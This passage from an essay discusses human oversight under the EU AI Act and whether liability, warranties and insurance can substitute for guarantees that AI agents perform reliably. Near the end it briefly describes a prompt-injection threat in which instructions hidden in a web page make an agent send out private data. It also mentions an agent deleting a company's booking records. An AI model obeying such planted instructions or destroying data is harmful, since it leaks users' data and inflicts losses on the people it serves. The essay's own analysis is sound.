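According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the EU AI Act will require effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people responsible must be able to watch for anomalies, guard against automation bias and interpret the system's output. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse that output.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

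An override button is fairly easy to provide and inspect. Staying alert to automation bias is much harder because instructions don't reliably prevent it, and Mitchell and colleagues complain that such requirements barely address whether a supervisor can realistically meet them at every decision. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that researchers distinguish between a control that a company has documented, one that operates while the agent works, and one that changes the outcome. A company could show an inspector a stop button and a trained employee beside it, and still not know how many of the agent's mistakes that employee would catch.

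## Can liability, insurance or a warranty take the place of a guarantee?

Suppose the company that sells the traveller's booking agent can't guarantee that the agent will buy the right ticket, but promises to pay her whenever it buys the wrong one. The company has promised what it will do after a failure, but the agent may fail just as often as before.

The duty to pay can come from the law, which makes people liable for some of the harm they cause. It can also come from a warranty, in which a seller promises a remedy if a product underperforms, or from an insurance policy, in which an insurer agrees to cover a loss in return for a premium.

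### When is compensation enough?

Compensation can replace a guarantee if money can repair the loss, whoever owes the money can pay, and the person can show that the agent failed. All three conditions are usually met when an agent books a ticket for the wrong day. A refund buys another ticket, most companies can afford the refund, and the ticket shows the date.

Compensation is often inadequate for serious failures. If an agent books the wrong ticket and the traveller misses a job interview, nobody can say what the interview was worth. A small software company may go bankrupt before it pays for the data its agent deleted. Someone who loses money on an agent's pension advice may be unable to prove that the advice was bad and not just unlucky. Compensation also comes late. After the PocketOS deletion, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms needed their booking records that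 day.

Insurance also doesn't make delegating worthwhile when the agent fails too often. In the earlier example, a success is worth 100 and a failure loses 10,000. If the agent succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, an insurer needs 10 per task to pay claims and perhaps 3 more for expenses and profit. Delegating is then worth 99.9 − 13, or 86.9, compared with 89.9 without insurance. Giving up 3 per task to avoid the risk of losing 10,000 is sensible for someone who could not survive that loss. But if the agent succeeds only 99 per cent of the time, the premium rises to 130 and delegating is worth −31, compared with 60 for doing the task by hand.

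A warranty can still be evidence that an agent is reliable. A seller who pays 10,000 for every failure loses an average of 10 per task if the agent fails once in a thousand tasks, and 100 if it fails once in a hundred. If sellers of both agents charged 20 per task for the warranty, only the seller of the more reliable agent would make money on it. The evidence is weaker if the seller has misjudged its own agent, or has so little money that it would never pay in full.

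### Moving the duty from the robot to its owners

Asimov's laws make the robot responsible for keeping people safe. Murphy and Woods objected in 2009 that robots could not reliably recognise people, judge their intentions or follow open-ended speech. That objection is weaker now that LLMs handle ordinary language far better, but their legal objection still holds. A robot is a product, and after an accident people look for whoever built it, instructed it badly or failed to stop it.

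They proposed three "laws of responsible robotics" instead:

- People may not deploy a robot unless it and the people working with it meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
- A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles. It might ignore a hacker, for example, and ask a junior employee to get a superior's confirmation.
- A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and still obeys the other two laws.

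Murphy and Woods complained that developers often left out simple protections, such as making a robot return home when it loses its radio signal. Developers can expect the signal to drop at some point, even if they can't predict when. Murphy and Woods also wanted robots to carry recorders like an aircraft's black box, which would help injured people show what went wrong. Their law about deployment applies before harm occurs, so an owner can't satisfy it just by paying afterwards.

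### What the law makes companies pay for

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. The chatbot had said that the customer, whose grandmother had died, could claim a reduced fare after his trip, but the airline's policy did not allow this. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. He had a screenshot of the answer, his loss was financial, and the airline could easily pay.

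The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The law is less settled for larger claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which a Minnesota solar company blamed false statements by Google's AI search feature for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents, so readers have reason to treat the paper's optimism about insurance with some caution.

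In the European Union, a revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if the manufacturer was not careless, and it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

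The Directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes, but not purely financial losses. It could help someone whose agent erased her family photographs. The traveller with the wrong ticket, or a company like PocketOS that lost business records, would have to rely on contracts or other laws instead.

### What insurers sell

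Many companies have some unintended cover for agents because their ordinary policies did not mention AI. Insurers are now removing it, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add a standard clause that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. The law firm Fenwick warns in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* that as insurers narrow each type of policy separately, a company may find that none of them covers it fully.

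A small market in dedicated policies has developed alongside the exclusions. The terms below come from the sellers and from *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 26 insurance products and exclusions.

| Product | When it pays | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla liability insurance | A customer or other party claims for harm because the AI performed worse than intended | Up to $25 million in total |
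| Armilla warranty insurance | An agent misses an objective that the seller promised in a contract | The contract must define the objective |
| AIUC liability insurance | An agent causes harm, for example by inventing facts or leaking data | Up to $50 million, tied to an audit against AIUC's own standard |
| Munich Re's aiSure | A seller owes money under a performance guarantee it gave its customers | A limit for each guarantee, and a premium that rises with use |

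The warranty products come closest to a guarantee of performance. According to Armilla's *AI Insurance*, its policy pays for the customer's remedy, so a young company can put a promise in writing without risking its own money. But the customer's protection depends on what the seller promises. If the seller promises that its agent will get 98 per cent of each month's bookings right, one disastrous booking in a hundred doesn't break the contract.

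Liability policies can have a similar gap. The Decoder's *Lloyd’s insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* reports that Armilla thinks its policy would have covered a case like Air Canada's if the chatbot had performed significantly below expectations. An airline whose chatbot was usually accurate could therefore owe a customer money for one invented answer and be unable to claim it from the insurer.

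It can be hard to tell which policy applies, as the PocketOS deletion shows. Under Chaucer's joint arrangement with Armilla, Chaucer's cyber policy is the main cover for breaches, and Armilla's policy covers harm from an AI system's behaviour where no cyber event has occurred. The deletion involved no attacker, so Armilla's policy seems to apply, but Armilla describes it as paying legal costs and liabilities, which might include claims by the rental firms but not PocketOS's own losses.

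The insurer would also have to decide how much of the loss was due to the agent, its access token or the hosting company. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model, but say that without proper records it is often impossible to tell these faults from mistakes in how a company set up its agent. Armilla itself tells buyers to ask whether their policy defines "caused by AI" or leaves the insurer to decide after a loss.

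Nobody outside the industry can yet say how reliably these policies pay out. Leung and colleagues found no published claims record for any of the AI products, though they relied on marketing material and public filings rather than signed contracts. They also report that cover does not match need. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although a database of 3,054 AI incidents contained no case of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

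### Setting a price without a history

In the earlier example, an insurer that thinks an agent fails once in a thousand tasks collects 13 per task. If the agent actually fails once in a hundred, the insurer pays out an average of 100 per task. It will eventually run out of money and be unable to pay its customers' claims.

Car insurers avoid such errors by studying years of claims. Agents change too quickly for that, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to use technical tests instead. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, says its own policy relied on such tests. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories to earn AIUC's certificate, AIUC-1.

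The company does not report how many tests its agents passed. If they had passed them all, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about one failure in 1,900 on similar tasks. If the tests were spread evenly across categories, the bound for any one category would be about 0.7 per cent. The tests were deliberate attempts to make the agents fail, so the failure rate on ordinary calls could be quite different. An insurer also has to estimate how much each failure would cost, which the tests don't measure.

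Insurance can be possible even when data is missing. Trout and colleagues point out that insurers in the 1970s priced nuclear accidents very accurately, though they had very few to study. But those insurers had engineers who inspected the plants, and agents change more often than reactors do.

### One fault, a thousand claims

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about ten claims a year, and should see more than 20 less than once every 500 years on average. It can charge each customer a little over $10,000 and keep a modest reserve.

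If all the customers' agents fail together because they run on the same model, the average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year. It would need a reserve a hundred times its annual premiums.

The risk lies between these extremes. Three companies' models account for over 80 per cent of business use, according to Trout and colleagues, although each company offers several models and most developers keep a backup from another supplier. Insurers have responded by setting low limits and excluding failures at the model companies. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the combined losses of many customers from one model's failure. A buyer's cover may therefore be weakest when a failure harms many other customers at the same time.

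### Does cover make people careless?

Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because someone else will pay. Suppose an agent fails once in a hundred tasks, each failure costs the user 10,000, and a check costing 10 catches 90 per cent of failures. Without insurance, each check saves her 90 on average. With full cover at a fixed premium, it saves her nothing, so she has no financial reason to make it. If she has to bear the first 2,000 of any loss, the check saves her 18 and is worth making. If she bears only the first 1,000, it saves her 9, slightly less than it costs.

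Insurers have other ways to encourage care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists charging riskier customers more, monitoring customers, and refusing to cover those who don't follow safety rules. The best reply to critics of insurance as a substitute for a guarantee is that an insurer that pays for failures has a reason to demand the tests and limits that a delegator wants but can't obtain herself.

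Anaesthesia is an encouraging precedent. After premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and American anaesthetists pooled their claims records to find safer methods, and doctors who adopted them paid 15 to 25 per cent less for insurance. Deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients to one in 100,000 by the 1990s, though it's hard to separate the insurers' contribution from other improvements in medicine.

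Insurers don't always behave this way. Trout acknowledges that some have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged policyholders to hide information. He also finds that insurers can do much less to improve safety where losses are small or the harm comes from a product, because sellers already have market reasons to take care. Many everyday agent failures fit that description.

AIUC's certificate shows both the promise and the weakness of this approach. It has 51 requirements, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. Trout and colleagues say that, of the four main AI standards they compared, only this one requires agents to reach set scores. Fortune (2025) reports that the price of insurance depends on how safe the agent is.

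But AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, compares this arrangement to the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. The company selling the agent also chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify, so a buyer has to check that the certificate covers the version she will use.

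AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed, but it is unclear how much. Leung and colleagues classify AIUC as a managing general agent, a firm that arranges policies while other insurers usually carry most of the risk.

### Losses that money can't repair

Insurers can sometimes do more by refusing cover than by paying claims. Leung and colleagues give the example of an agent that can access private data, read material from strangers and send messages out. An attacker could use instructions hidden in a web page to make the agent send out the data. They argue that the owner should remove one of the three abilities before anyone considers insuring the agent.

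The same reasoning applies even more strongly to harms that no payment can undo. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for disasters costing more than $50 billion, but smaller losses can also be beyond compensation. A hospital can insure itself against the damages it would owe if an agent ordered a fatal dose. That protects the hospital's finances and may support the patient's family. To protect the patient, the insurer would have had to refuse cover until the hospital required a pharmacist to approve every dangerous dose.
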